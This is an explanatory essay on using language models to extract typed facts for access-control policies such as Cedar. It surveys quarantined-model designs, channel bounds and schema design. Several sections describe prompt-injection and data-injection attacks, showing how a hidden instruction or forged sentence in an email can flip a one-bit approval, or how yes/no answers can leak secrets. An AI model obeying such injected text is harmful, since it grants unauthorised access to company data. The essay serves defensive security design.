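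We can measure narrowness using information theory. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running AI agents, and one of its examples is an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write. The agent never reads a report. Instead, a small program passes the report to a fresh model that has no files, network access or other powers, and asks it one question, such as whether the report describes a fault in a particular component. The program reduces the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply, a failure or a timeout as "unclear".

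However cleverly an attacker writes the page, its only influence on the main agent is the choice among three words. The amount of influence has an upper bound:

```
I(page; answer) ≤ H(answer) ≤ log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits
```

I is mutual information, which measures how much the answer depends on the page, and H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is. The first inequality holds because an answer can't convey more information about the page than it contains. Entropy is greatest when all answers are equally likely, so with three possible answers it is at most log₂ 3.

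*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the general form. A filter passes any message in a fixed set D and replaces every other message with a single "invalid" symbol, so each message carries at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits, where |D| is the number of messages in D. If D contains only "yes" and "no", and "unclear" serves as the invalid symbol, the limit is again log₂ 3 bits.

The bound holds only if the designer fixes the list of answers before the model reads the page and the timing of the reply reveals nothing more than the answer itself. It also applies to each call separately, so an agent that may ask any number of questions has no overall limit. Ten calls, for example, can carry up to 15.8 bits, enough to select one of 59,049 combinations.

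The model extracts three facts for Dana's request. Approval has two possible values, purpose has three and export has two, so there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, which can carry at most 3.58 bits. A free-text message of 100 characters, drawn from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, could carry up to 657 bits.

A wider type is sometimes better. If the export field allowed "unclear" for requests like Dana's, which don't mention an export, there would be 18 combinations, or 4.17 bits, about 0.6 bits more than without it. The company would then know when it had no evidence about an export, and its policy could be to refuse or ask a person.

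### Later systems

Later designs keep the quarantined model but differ in who chooses the questions and when. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that use websites. The system hides reviews, comments and other untrusted parts of a page behind labelled placeholders. The agent can ask a quarantined model about any hidden part and choose the type of the answer when it asks, so nobody has to design a schema for each task in advance.

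None of the attacks the researchers tried succeeded, and the agents completed about as many tasks as unprotected ones on the researchers' own test sites, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, a real platform for software projects, the agents couldn't do tasks that needed a text answer, such as naming a requested feature. The researchers restored those tasks by letting the quarantined model return text if the user approves it first. Safety then depends on a user who may be tired of prompts noticing when the text is malicious.

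In *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026), the agent commits to a short program before each action. Before the untrusted content comes in, the program fixes which questions the quarantined model will answer and what the system may do with the answers. For instance, a review can supply the words that the agent types into a "Description" field, but it can't make the agent type them into "Title". In 6,000 runs without attacks, the system completed 53.55% of tasks, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for an earlier design that planned the whole task in advance.

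That result nearly eliminates the loss of usefulness, but narrow types only partly explain it, since the quarantined model may also return free text. The system keeps that text away from the model that chooses actions, much as Willison's sealed variables do. This technique is less useful for access policies, because a rule has to test a value, not just pass it along.

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) relax the types in *Twin Agent*, arguing that rigid types make agents less useful and take too much work to design. Their quarantined agent may send short hints in plain English, of at most 100 characters in the bug-fixing tests, and a detector blocks any that look like an attack. With GPT-5.2, the protected agent fixed 62.5% of bugs, slightly more than the unprotected one, and no standard attack succeeded. An attack designed specifically for this system worked in 11 of 232 cases, and Hu and colleagues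 say their design offers no formal guarantee. Giving up that guarantee for flexibility may be reasonable for a bug-fixing assistant, but it is a poor trade for access decisions, where a few typed values usually suffice and a single failure can release a database.

### Injected instructions and false evidence

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, distinguish two kinds of attack that arrive in the same text. In prompt injection, the text contains instructions to the model. In data injection, it contains false or harmful information, and the system does the damage while carrying out its proper task. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and the agent finds an attacker's guide. The attacker doesn't have to override the user's request, because the user already asked the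 agent to follow the guide it finds.

Narrow types give only partial protection against the first kind of attack and none against the second. Jacob and colleagues exclude incorrect or bogus inputs from their threat model because such inputs don't change the agent's task, but they acknowledge that an attacker could still use them to mislead the privileged model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the same point about separating instructions from data in general, noting that an agent that follows no outside instructions can still act on poisoned data.

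The email in Dana's case could go wrong in four ways.

| What the email contains | Value for "approval is unconditional" | Does the narrow type help? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction to export the database | no, if the model reads the rest correctly | yes, because no field can carry the instruction |
| A hidden instruction to report the approval as unconditional | **yes** | no |
| A forged sentence saying that legal has signed off | **yes** | no |
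| The manager's real condition, which the model overlooks | **yes** | no |

The last three produce the same value, so Cedar can't distinguish them. The email in the second row contains an injected instruction, and a type that can't carry instructions doesn't stop it. The instruction only has to reach the quarantined model, which reads free text by design and then passes a valid "yes" through the narrow channel.

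Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, reaches the same conclusion by analysing agents under attack with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. For designs with a quarantined model, Dongol assumes that an injection can only corrupt the model's answer, but that the attacker fully controls that answer. The answer may also depend on anything in the question, including secrets. Even a yes/no answer can therefore leak a confidential record one bit at a time, so an extraction prompt should contain the email and little else.

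Stopping injection isn't enough, because a system can pass Dongol's test of security and still release data to anyone willing to lie. The test compares an agent with an imaginary twin that never obeys untrusted text, and counts a leak only if the twin would not have leaked the same information. In one example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who injects "send your calendar" gets only what a genuine meeting request would have obtained, so the agent passes. Similarly, if a forged approval is enough to get Dana the database, the test doesn't count an injected instruction that gets it for her as a leak.

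The harm from one wrong value depends on what the value is used for. Nikolić and colleagues accept that an attacker could flip the answer to "Is this issue marked as critical?", but note that this usually makes the agent less useful rather than causing a security breach. They see more danger when the agent has to choose one item from several and an attacker gets it to pick the wrong one. The danger is greater still in an access policy, because its typed values decide who gets access. The model can return 12 combinations of values for Dana's request, and two of them lead to access. Both have an unconditional approval and no export, with a purpose of either audit or support. Her request already has the right purpose and no export, so the attacker only needs to flip the yes/no value for approval, a single bit that any bound on the channel would allow.

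The types still reduce what an attacker can achieve. A model with direct access to the database might export it, delete it or open it to someone else. An attacker who controls only the three extracted facts can at most get this request approved, and only if the company's records show that Dana is employed and that the approver owns the data.

Some applications can also limit the effect of a false value. The shopping agent takes the median score across reviews, and Nikolić's system examines each review in a separate call, so an attacker needs to control a large share of the reviews to change the result. Dana's company has only one email from one manager, so it needs another way to check that the approval is real and that legal has signed off.

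## The case for keeping models out of the decision path

Those who want no model at decision time argue that Dana's company should collect approvals in a form that a program can check, instead of relying on the manager's email. Then no model would need to interpret the email and risk misreading it.

Windley, who has written a book on authorization, makes the strongest case in *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)*. Authorization determines who may do what, with which data and under which conditions, and a model has no authority to give. Windley mainly objects to writing access rules into prompts, such as "only summarize documents the user is allowed to see", because such instructions don't limit what a model can do. In Windley's design, a policy engine decides first, an enforcement point then restricts the data to what the user may see, and the application builds the prompt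 only after that, so the model can't reveal restricted documents because it never receives them.

Windley has in mind systems that answer questions about stored data, where the company already has the facts its rules need. Dana's case is harder because one of the facts is in an email. But the email counts only because the manager has authority over the database, and the company could record his use of that authority directly.

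### Replacing the email with records

This suggests a further argument, beyond those in Windley's essay, that a decision often seems to need judgment because a record is missing. Legal has either signed off on Dana's request or it hasn't. A model has to rely on the manager's sentence only because nobody recorded Legal's answer where a program could look it up.

| Fact the policy needs | Source now | Possible replacement |
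|---|---|---|
| Employed | company records | none needed |
| Approver owns the data | company records | none needed |
| Approval is unconditional | manager's email | signed approvals from the manager and, if he asks for it, from legal |
| Purpose | Dana's request | the number of an open audit or support ticket |
| Export requested | Dana's request | none needed if exporting requires its own permission |

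The approval form could offer the manager three choices: approve, refuse, or approve once legal agrees. The third would send a task to the legal team and keep the request pending. When no approval is outstanding, the form's software sets `approval_unconditional` to true, so the Cedar rule can stay as it is. A digital signature on each approval shows who gave it and that nobody has altered it since. The manager can withdraw the approval, and the next lookup returns the new status.

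Records can also show a person's purpose. Google's sample classification limits sensitive data to groups with a business purpose, so an employee's purpose can be inferred from her group. HubSpot built an access rule engine that uses team memberships and ticket information. Records like these could also help the contractor who needs the database at midnight to trace a breach. The company could permit access to anyone who is on call while a security incident is open, and it could check both conditions without a model.

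The source of a fact matters as much as its type. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives a Cedar rule for bulk discounts that tests the customer's tier and the order size. The tier comes from a signed login token, which a model can't alter, but the order size comes from a model's tool call, so only the tier is protected from a model's mistakes. With the replacements in the table, no fact about Dana would depend on a model, so a hidden instruction or forged sentence in an email would have no effect. An attacker would have to take over the manager's account or corrupt the records.

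Skipping a lookup can expose user accounts. Muncaster (2026), in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, reported that people gained unauthorized access through an AI tool after email verification failed during password resets. A database query can check an email address against an account without any understanding of language.

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) gives a small example from outside access control. A team asked a model to turn industrial shift logs into structured summaries. Every output was valid JSON, a standard data format, but none had content in every required section. The team then checked whether each output field's value already existed in the log. Over half did, so software now copies those values, and the model only classifies records and interprets free text.

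This division of work between software and model raised the share of complete summaries from 0% to 47%. All the remaining failures came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions and the software left those sections empty. The team then made the software record what it had examined and that it had found nothing, which raised the share to 73% and then to 100%. The test used only 15 synthetic logs and checked whether sections were present, not whether the model's classifications were right. The lesson about recording absences also applies to Dana's silence about an export.

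### Models that draft rules

People can keep models out of access decisions and still use them to prepare the rules. In Windley's *Policy Authoring and Analysis with AI* (2025), a person uses a model to find out why the current policies let a user named Kate view a document, and then to suggest ways to stop her without affecting anyone else. The suggestions might include adding a forbid rule, narrowing an existing permit rule or writing an exception with "unless". The person chooses among them and reviews every line before the change takes effect.

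That review is necessary, because models write valid rules much more reliably than correct ones. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave models 375 written requirements and had each produce a Cedar policy in one attempt. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar 97.9% of the time and a fully correct policy 33.6% of the time. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% and 30.7%. In one example from the paper, a finance manager can pay invoices only in business hours. Each invoice must also have been approved, except when the manager is on the corporate network. An easy mistake is to give the network exception its own permit rule:

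```
Required:  business_hours && (invoice_approved || corporate_network)
Mistaken:  (business_hours && invoice_approved) || corporate_network
```

The mistaken version lets a manager on the corporate network issue payments at night.

A solver can find this kind of error before the rule takes effect, if someone has stated what the rule should allow. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) breaks a document into small conditions, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves each one. The software combines the approved conditions into floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. A model then drafts the policy. If the draft misses a floor or crosses a ceiling, the solver usually returns a specific request that shows the error, and the model tries again.

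On 200 test cases, this process produced a policy equivalent to the reference in 89.0%, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar completed 197 cases, so 19 policies passed its checks but weren't equivalent to the reference. The solver can't detect a misreading that the reviewer has approved. For example, if a musician lets "band members" download her album and the reviewer accepts a condition that tests only for the role "band member", members of every other band can download it too.

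Ordinary software tests help less. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had a model translate 372 statements into Rego, then compiled each result and ran generated tests on it. Their system passed every check on 50.3% of the statements, compared with 15.3% for a single prompt. They warn that a compiler can accept errors such as turning "the assigned nurse" into any nurse.

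### A template, a compiler and a back-translation

Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) leave even less of the drafting to the model in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*. Next Generation Access Control is a NIST standard that stores a policy as a graph. The nodes are users, resources and their attributes. The edges show which attributes belong together and who may or may not do what. A separate list holds duties the system must carry out in response to events.

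For each sentence of a policy document, the model fills in a template stating who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under what condition. A grammar blocks any output that doesn't fit the template. A compiler then builds the graph and links every rule to its source sentence. The compiler is deterministic, so the same completed template always gives the same policy.

To check the meaning by back-translation, software writes each rule as a plain English sentence from a fixed pattern, and a separate model call judges whether the source sentence states that rule. Five simple checks that don't use a model look for other signs of misreading, such as a sentence that contains "may" but produced no permission. The company enforces the policy only after a person reviews whatever either process flags.

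| Measure, on 714 sentences from four public datasets | Result |
|---|---|
| Outputs that compile | 100% (95.5% without the grammar) |
| Faithful to the sentence, allowing minor problems | 95.7% |
| Correct with no problem at all | 77.0% |
| Sentences flagged for review | 75 (10.5%) |
| Errors among the flagged sentences | 26 of 31 |

If reviewers correct every error in the flagged sentences, 5 errors remain in 714 sentences, or 0.7%. The researchers marked the outputs themselves, with help from a language model, but they didn't know which system had produced each one.

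Three of the five missed errors were dropped conditions, the same mistake that would give Dana the database. Conditions can also be lost at enforcement. NIST's reference software, the Policy Machine, can't test them, so the pipeline's default export grants conditional permissions unconditionally. This gives too much access for 98 of 715 permissions. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that leaves these permissions out and lists them for the application to check. The Policy Machine returned the expected decision on all 390 test requests, but this shows only that it enforces the compiled graph correctly, not that the graph matches the document.

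The fixed English pattern matters because a model's own explanation of a policy is a poor test of accuracy. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) had models explain 587 Amazon Web Services policies and then, in a fresh session, rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. A solver compared each rebuilt policy with the original. The models also explained each rebuilt policy, and the researchers measured how similar the two explanations were.

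For models that reason before answering, the explanations were 90.7% to 96.0% similar, but the share of equivalent policies ranged from 36.0% to 93.7%, compared with 15.4% to 45.8% for other models. A consistent explanation therefore doesn't guarantee an equivalent policy, though Grok 3, the best model, did well on both measures. The similarity score compares general meaning, so two texts can score highly even if one omits an exception. The reasoning models were also given the policy itself and had to predict its decisions on sample requests, half of which it allowed. They were right only 59.1% to 67.9% of the time. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

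People find policies hard to read too, which makes the line-by-line review Windley relies on less dependable. The same researchers showed 41 engineers and graduate students two policies that differed in wording but allowed exactly the same requests. Only 16 correctly answered that the change had removed no access. That rose to 38 when they used a tool that computes what each policy allows and uses a model to simplify the result. Everyone tried without the tool first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Still, a company that relies on human review should give reviewers the computed effect of a change as well as its text.

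### How Meta turns a model's findings into rules

A company can also learn rules from a model's past answers. In June 2026, Meta described such a system, which classifies data so that other software can enforce privacy rules, including rules on access. A field called "age" may hold a person's age, which needs protection, or how long a cached file may be kept, which doesn't.

1. Software collects evidence about the field, such as the code that uses it and where its data comes from, and condenses this into a brief. It hides any existing privacy label so that the model can't copy the answer.
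2. If a known rule matches, the rule supplies the category. This settles about 85% of requests in single-digit milliseconds, or within about 40 milliseconds including the time to gather evidence.
3. A model classifies the other 15%, which are new or ambiguous. This takes seconds and about 400 times as much computing.
4. Each night, a separate process samples the decisions and checks them against labels that people have reviewed. A different model judges the evidence under three sets of instructions, and people settle disputed or high-risk cases.
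5. Software searches for stable patterns that could become rules. A candidate based on one field must cover at least two examples, at least 80% of them in the same category. A candidate that combines fields needs ten examples and 95%.
6. Each candidate must pass a test on reviewed labels it has not been fitted to, then run in shadow mode, where the system logs its answers without using them. A person approves any rule that could change how the company protects sensitive data.

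The system stores the versions of the evidence, rules and prompt used for each decision. Meta's engineers used such a record to work out why one field had received its label, without rerunning the model.

On these figures, the 15% of requests that reach the model use nearly 99% of the computing, so each new rule saves a lot of computing. But the 85% figure measures only how often a rule applies, and Meta published no overall accuracy figure. One broad rule increased coverage but missed more of a sensitive category in shadow mode, and the team narrowed it before release.

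Meta's system is therefore only partly an example of keeping models out of decisions. Rules classify familiar data, but a model classifies unfamiliar data, and the enforcement software receives both results in the same format. Meta sends low-confidence classifications and rare sensitive categories to people, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

The method also depends on repetition. A field keeps its meaning across many requests, so one reviewed rule can replace many model calls. The email from Dana's manager matters for only one request. Still, if a model read a collection of old emails and found that managers often make approval depend on legal, the company could add that choice to its form.

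### When the evidence exists only as text

The main objection to forms is that they move interpretation to the person filling them in. If the form offers only "approve" and "refuse", Dana's manager may click "approve" and assume legal will check later. The company then has a signed, unconditional approval that he never meant to give, and no email that would reveal the mistake. Dana might choose "audit" because she knows it works. People also click through requests without much thought, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. *How should we control access to user data?*, a company strategy document, warns that adding requirements without automating them is likely to encourage workarounds.

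Some evidence also arrives in documents from people who will never use the company's form, such as a court order or a customer's letter withdrawing consent.

Supporters of records can reply that the manager is the right person to interpret his own approval. He knows what he meant and has the authority to decide, and the form can tell him before he clicks that Dana will get access immediately. A model reading his email afterwards has only the words. If he chooses wrongly, the company knows whom to ask. To catch misuse, the strategy document proposes showing the security and compliance team every manually written reason for access, and alerting a person's manager if that person repeatedly relies on such reasons. For a court order, a trained employee can enter the facts and attach the original.

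The reply is persuasive about responsibility but doesn't settle the question of accuracy. Neither Windley nor the strategy document reports how often people fill in such forms wrongly, so a company can't assume that a manager's click is more reliable than a current model's reading of his email. The company could find out by keeping a comment box on the form and having a model compare the comment with the choice. If the manager clicks "approve" and writes "once legal has signed off", the software can hold the request and ask him which he meant.

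## Where fact ends and judgment begins

Software that compares the manager's comment with his choice needs a model to report what the manager wrote in his comment. The fields the model has to fill in largely determine whether it only reports or also decides part of the case. A company could record the email from Dana's manager in at least three ways.

| Field | Allowed values | Value for "Fine by me once legal has signed off." |
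|---|---|---|
| `approved` | yes, no | yes or no, depending on how one treats a condition |
| `approval` | unconditional, conditional, refused, absent, unclear | conditional |
| `approval_quote` | exact words and their position | "once legal has signed off", characters 12 to 36 |

To fill in `approved`, the model has to decide whether a conditional yes counts as a yes, which the email doesn't make clear. Some companies may let contractors start before legal finishes its review, and others may not. Whichever value the model returns, it has made a policy choice inside the extraction layer. The engine then receives only a yes or no, and a reviewer who sees `context.approved` in the Cedar rule has no reason to suspect that the model made that choice.

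The rule in Dana's policy tests `approval_unconditional`, which is better because it names the condition that matters. But a "no" could still mean that the manager set a condition, that he refused, or that his email never mentions the database. If the company sends the legal team every request that fails this test, the team will receive outright refusals too.

The five-valued `approval` field records these cases as different values, and the policy determines how each is treated. The model still has to interpret what the manager meant in the email, including recognising that "once" introduces a condition, but it doesn't have to decide what the company permits.

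A quotation requires the least interpretation, but a rule can't test it, so it works best as evidence stored next to `approval`. The model still chooses which words to copy. If it copies only "Fine by me" and leaves out the condition, the quotation will still pass a check that its words appear in the email. Recording the quotation's position is also difficult. Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026) note in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* that copied text is ambiguous when a phrase occurs twice, and that models' character counts are sensitive to spaces and punctuation. In their system, the model copies the words, and software then finds them in the source and gives each passage an identifier.

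### One email, two companies

A better model can't rescue the `approved` field, and a short proof explains why. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, studied filters that inspect messages between AI agents. Let w be a complete situation, including the people involved and the policy that applies. O(w) is the text that the filter receives, and A(w) is 1 if the action is authorized and 0 if it isn't. The proposition is:

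```
If O(w₀) = O(w₁) and A(w₀) ≠ A(w₁), then no deterministic
function of O decides correctly in both w₀ and w₁.
```

A deterministic function gets the same input in both situations, so it returns the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. Guessing doesn't help, because a randomized filter that answers "authorized" with probability p has an expected accuracy of ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ when the two situations are weighted equally.

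Xiao illustrated this with 64 pairs of cases in which an agent summarises someone's contact details. Within each pair, the task, the retrieved details and the proposed reply were byte-for-byte identical, but a separate policy allowed the reply in one case and prohibited it in the other. A filter that always gave the same answer was right in 64 of the 128 cases, and one that consulted the policy was right in all 128. Xiao built the pairs this way, so the scores illustrate the proof and don't measure how well any real filter works.

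The proposition is almost obvious, but it helps identify fields that no model can fill in reliably. For example, a model cannot determine the value of `legal_has_signed_off` from the manager's email, because the email reads the same whether or not legal has agreed.

The same reasoning applies to `approved`. Suppose w₀ is a company that accepts conditional approvals and w₁ is a company that doesn't. For the same email, the correct value is "yes" at w₀ and "no" at w₁. A model can be right at both only if its prompt contains each company's policy, but then it is applying the policy, which was supposed to be the engine's job. The correct value of `approval`, by contrast, is "conditional" at both companies.

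Schema designers can test a field by asking whether two organisations with opposite policies would want the same value from the same text. If they wouldn't, the field contains a judgment. Xiao doesn't propose this test.

### General words in hard cases

Fields such as `legitimate_purpose` and `sensitive` fail this test, though in easy cases nobody notices. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the difficulty in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the rule covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this indeterminacy open texture. General terms apply without argument to familiar cases, but eventually a case comes up that shares only some features with them. Whoever applies the rule then has to make "a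 choice between open alternatives".

A more detailed rule reduces the problem but can't remove it. Rule writers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Someone who banned vehicles to keep the park quiet never weighed that quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car. Hart also warned against giving a word one rigid meaning to avoid such choices, because that settles future cases "in the dark".

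A yes/no field for "legitimate purpose" would have the model decide what the company should tolerate whenever a case is unclear. An audit named in Dana's contract is plainly a legitimate purpose for reading customer data, unlike curiosity about a neighbour, but it is less clear whether she may use last year's records to prepare a bid for the next audit. A "sensitive" field has the same problem, since a card number is sensitive by any standard but a list of purchases may or may not reveal an illness. ConLeash, a permission system in which a model labels data as tainted or untainted, leaves such choices to the model.

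*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes what can go wrong when a model applies only one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones. One risk, called normative smuggling, is that the model's criteria replace the user's and the result looks like a neutral finding. For example, a hiring manager who asks for the most "qualified" candidate gets a name, although "qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or working well in a team. Another risk is that the answer hides borderline cases. An Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depict "sex acts", and a plain yes or no about the Bible would hide that people could reasonably argue either way. Typed fields make both risks harder to notice, because a yes/no value has no room for the hedges a model might include in prose.

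Defining the term helps with only part of this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a word has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. A company can remove the ambiguity of "sensitive" by defining it as "likely to harm the customer if published", but someone still has to decide how likely and how much harm. Models don't settle such questions consistently. *Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, found that small changes to the prompt, model or settings can reverse a legal interpretation.

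In much of an access policy, fact is easy to separate from judgment. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which discusses formal verification of legal rules, gives deadlines, tax computations and eligibility rules as examples of law that may suit formal treatment, and reasonableness standards and balancing tests as examples of open-textured analysis. Dates, ticket numbers and approvers' names are closer to the first group.

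### Disagreement over court decisions

Knap and colleagues measured how much such fields differ in practice. They sampled 200 descriptions of driving under the influence and 200 of driving despite a ban from Slovak criminal judgments. Two of four law students independently annotated each description. Someone who had not taken part in the original annotation and saw no model outputs then resolved the annotators' disagreements to produce reference labels. For driving under the influence, the researchers used an initial schema and then one they revised after seeing the early results.

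They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

```
κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)
```

Pₒ is the share of cases in which two sets of labels agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each label occurs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For instance, two students using the revised schema gave the same reason for a police check 59.5% of the time. Their kappa was 0.47, which implies that chance would have produced about 24% agreement.

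The table gives kappa for the seven fields with fixed categories. The last four columns are for the revised schema, and the model is GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Field | Two people, initial schema | Two people, revised schema | Model, two runs | Model and GPT-5 | Model and reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle type | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Substance used | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
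| Type of road | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Measuring method | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Licence status | −0.03 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Refused testing | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Reason for check | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

On every field, the model's outputs from two runs agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. The gap was large for licence status, where agreement was 0.90 between runs but only 0.51 with the reference labels. A company that ran its extractor twice on Dana's email and got "approved: yes" both times would have learned little about whether "yes" was right.

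The reason for the check was the hardest field to label. The students disagreed over whether erratic driving meant that the police suspected intoxication or had seen a traffic violation, and so did the models. A swerving car can be evidence of both, and the schema had no rule for choosing between them. Knap and colleagues conclude that the category needs a more explicit decision rule. Revising the schema raised human agreement on this field from almost zero to 0.47, but the model's accuracy fell from 21.7% to 15.6%.

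Licence status and refused testing raise a different problem, which is how to treat facts the text doesn't state. If a judgment mentions no missing or revoked licence, the extractor needs a rule for whether to infer a valid one. Likewise, a breath-test reading suggests the driver did not refuse the test, but the text may not say so. The researchers argue a schema must specify which inferences the extractor may make. Dana's silence about an export requires the same kind of instruction.

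Better instructions helped overall. The model's accuracy on categorized values rose from 51.8% to 69.6%, and its accuracy on the substance used rose from 39.9% to 92.3%. Agreement between the students also rose on all seven fields, though practice may explain part of that.

For driving despite a ban, the schema used specific questions with fixed categories or formats, and the model scored 0.92 to 0.98 against the reference labels on the three date fields. It scored 0.08 on whether the driver had committed an additional traffic violation. Such violations were rare, and both people and models often overlooked them. Dates are easier to extract under any schema, so comparing the two offences doesn't show how much the better questions helped.

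People can disagree about a field because their instructions were incomplete, even when the field doesn't require judgment. In the driving-ban cases, the students' kappa for vehicle type was only 0.35, while the model matched the reference labels at 0.88. The students had handled partly anonymised descriptions differently, and one more line of instructions would probably have fixed that.

### Writing the schema

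A schema should therefore collect observations before conclusions. For the police check, it could have separate fields for whether the judgment mentions erratic driving, a smell of alcohol or a named traffic offence, and a written rule would then use those fields to assign the reason. For Dana, the model can report the purpose she states and any ticket she cites without deciding whether the purpose is legitimate. For a document, it can report that the text contains names, card numbers or diagnoses without deciding whether these are sensitive.

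Contested definitions belong in the policy, where people can read and change them. If the company decides that purchase histories are sensitive, it adds them to a list and runs the updated rule on the stored facts, provided that the schema already records purchase histories as a category. If the definition is in the extraction prompt, the company has to process every document again and can't easily tell whether a decision changed because of the new definition or because the model read something differently. Hart describes a similar arrangement, in which a legislature requires an industry to charge a "fair rate" and leaves an administrative body to specify what that means for each industry.

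Each field also needs a value for inconclusive evidence. Without one, the model has to pick another value, and its choice can be arbitrary. The extraction prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models extract structured data from images, includes a rule for required fields that the model can't fill. The model should use the schema's default if there is one, and otherwise the first value on the list. It may return null (an explicit empty value) only if the schema allows it. Dana's purpose field lists "audit", "support" and "other", in that order. Under this rule, the model would return "audit" for a request that stated no purpose, which satisfies the policy.

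This precaution is still necessary with newer models. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review that covers research on legal interpretation among other topics, reports that leading models are less sensitive than smaller ones to how a prompt frames a question. They can still give implausible answers when the prompt demands a yes or no.

"Absent" and "unclear" should be separate values. An email about another topic contains no approval, while "Should be OK, I think" may or may not be one. A field missing from the output is a third case, because it means the extraction failed. *ExtractBench* (2026), another test of structured extraction, similarly distinguishes between fields with a value, fields that are explicitly empty and fields that are missing. It can therefore separate omissions, where the model misses information in the source, from hallucinations, where it invents some. For Dana's company,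 omitting a condition is more dangerous than inventing one.

The policy then has to state what happens for every value, including "unclear".

| Value of `approval` | A possible policy |
|---|---|
| unconditional | test the remaining conditions |
| conditional | look up whether legal has signed off, and hold the request until it has |
| refused | deny |
| absent | deny, and tell Dana that she needs an approval |
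| unclear | ask the manager what he meant |

A permit rule that requires `context.approval == "unconditional"` lets in only requests with unconditional approval. One that requires `context.approval != "refused"` also lets in requests whose approval is conditional, absent or unclear.

Cedar needs extra code around it to hold a request or ask someone, but an engine can itself return more than two outcomes. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for exploring legal and other arguments. A model translates a user's plain English into formal statements, the user confirms them, and a deterministic engine labels each conclusion accepted, rejected, undecided or absent. One example is a lawsuit between two men over who owned a valuable baseball. If the user adds an assumption about fairness, the conclusion that the men should share the proceeds changes from absent to undecided.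 An access engine with such labels could pass undecided cases to a person without extra code.

### The case against finer fields

Critics of detailed schemas can reply that every new value gives the model another chance to be wrong. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (Murin, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. Murin had models fill in 17 fields about hospital discharge summaries, such as whether the patient had a kidney injury. The allowed values were "yes", "no" and "not documented", where "no" meant the summary explicitly ruled the finding out. Three differently worded prompts used this schema.

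The models evidently had trouble telling an explicit denial from missing information. Across 6,500 summaries, the prompts produced 24,523 disagreements, 98.1% of which involved "not documented". The rest were between "yes" and "no". When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", 68.6% of the disagreements disappeared, leaving 7,688. On a smaller sample, the merge raised the larger model's median kappa from 0.68 to 0.91.

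Merging categories always removes some disagreements, as Murin acknowledges, and the study measured agreement without checking which answers were right. Still, the study gives designers a reason to add a value only when the policy will use it. If Dana's company would grant access both when she says she needs no export and when she doesn't mention one, separating the two adds disagreement for no benefit. If the company wants to treat them differently, Murin's results suggest a separate field for whether the request mentions exports at all. The company can't use merging to remove the 29.4% of disagreements between "yes" and "not documented", and for an approval these are the disagreements that would change who gets access.

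A related objection is that splitting a question can lose the meaning of the whole. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tests how accurately models judge whether a reference text supports an answer when they break the answer into parts and when they judge it as a whole. On one dataset, judging the whole was more accurate for all four models tested, by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points, and most of the gap came from answers with only partial support. On another dataset, splitting was at least as accurate for every model.

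The partial cases should worry Dana's company because a conditional approval is one of them. A model that treats "Fine by me" and "once legal has signed off" as separate statements may record an approval and a remark about legal, missing the condition. The five-valued `approval` field avoids this by making the model classify the whole email.

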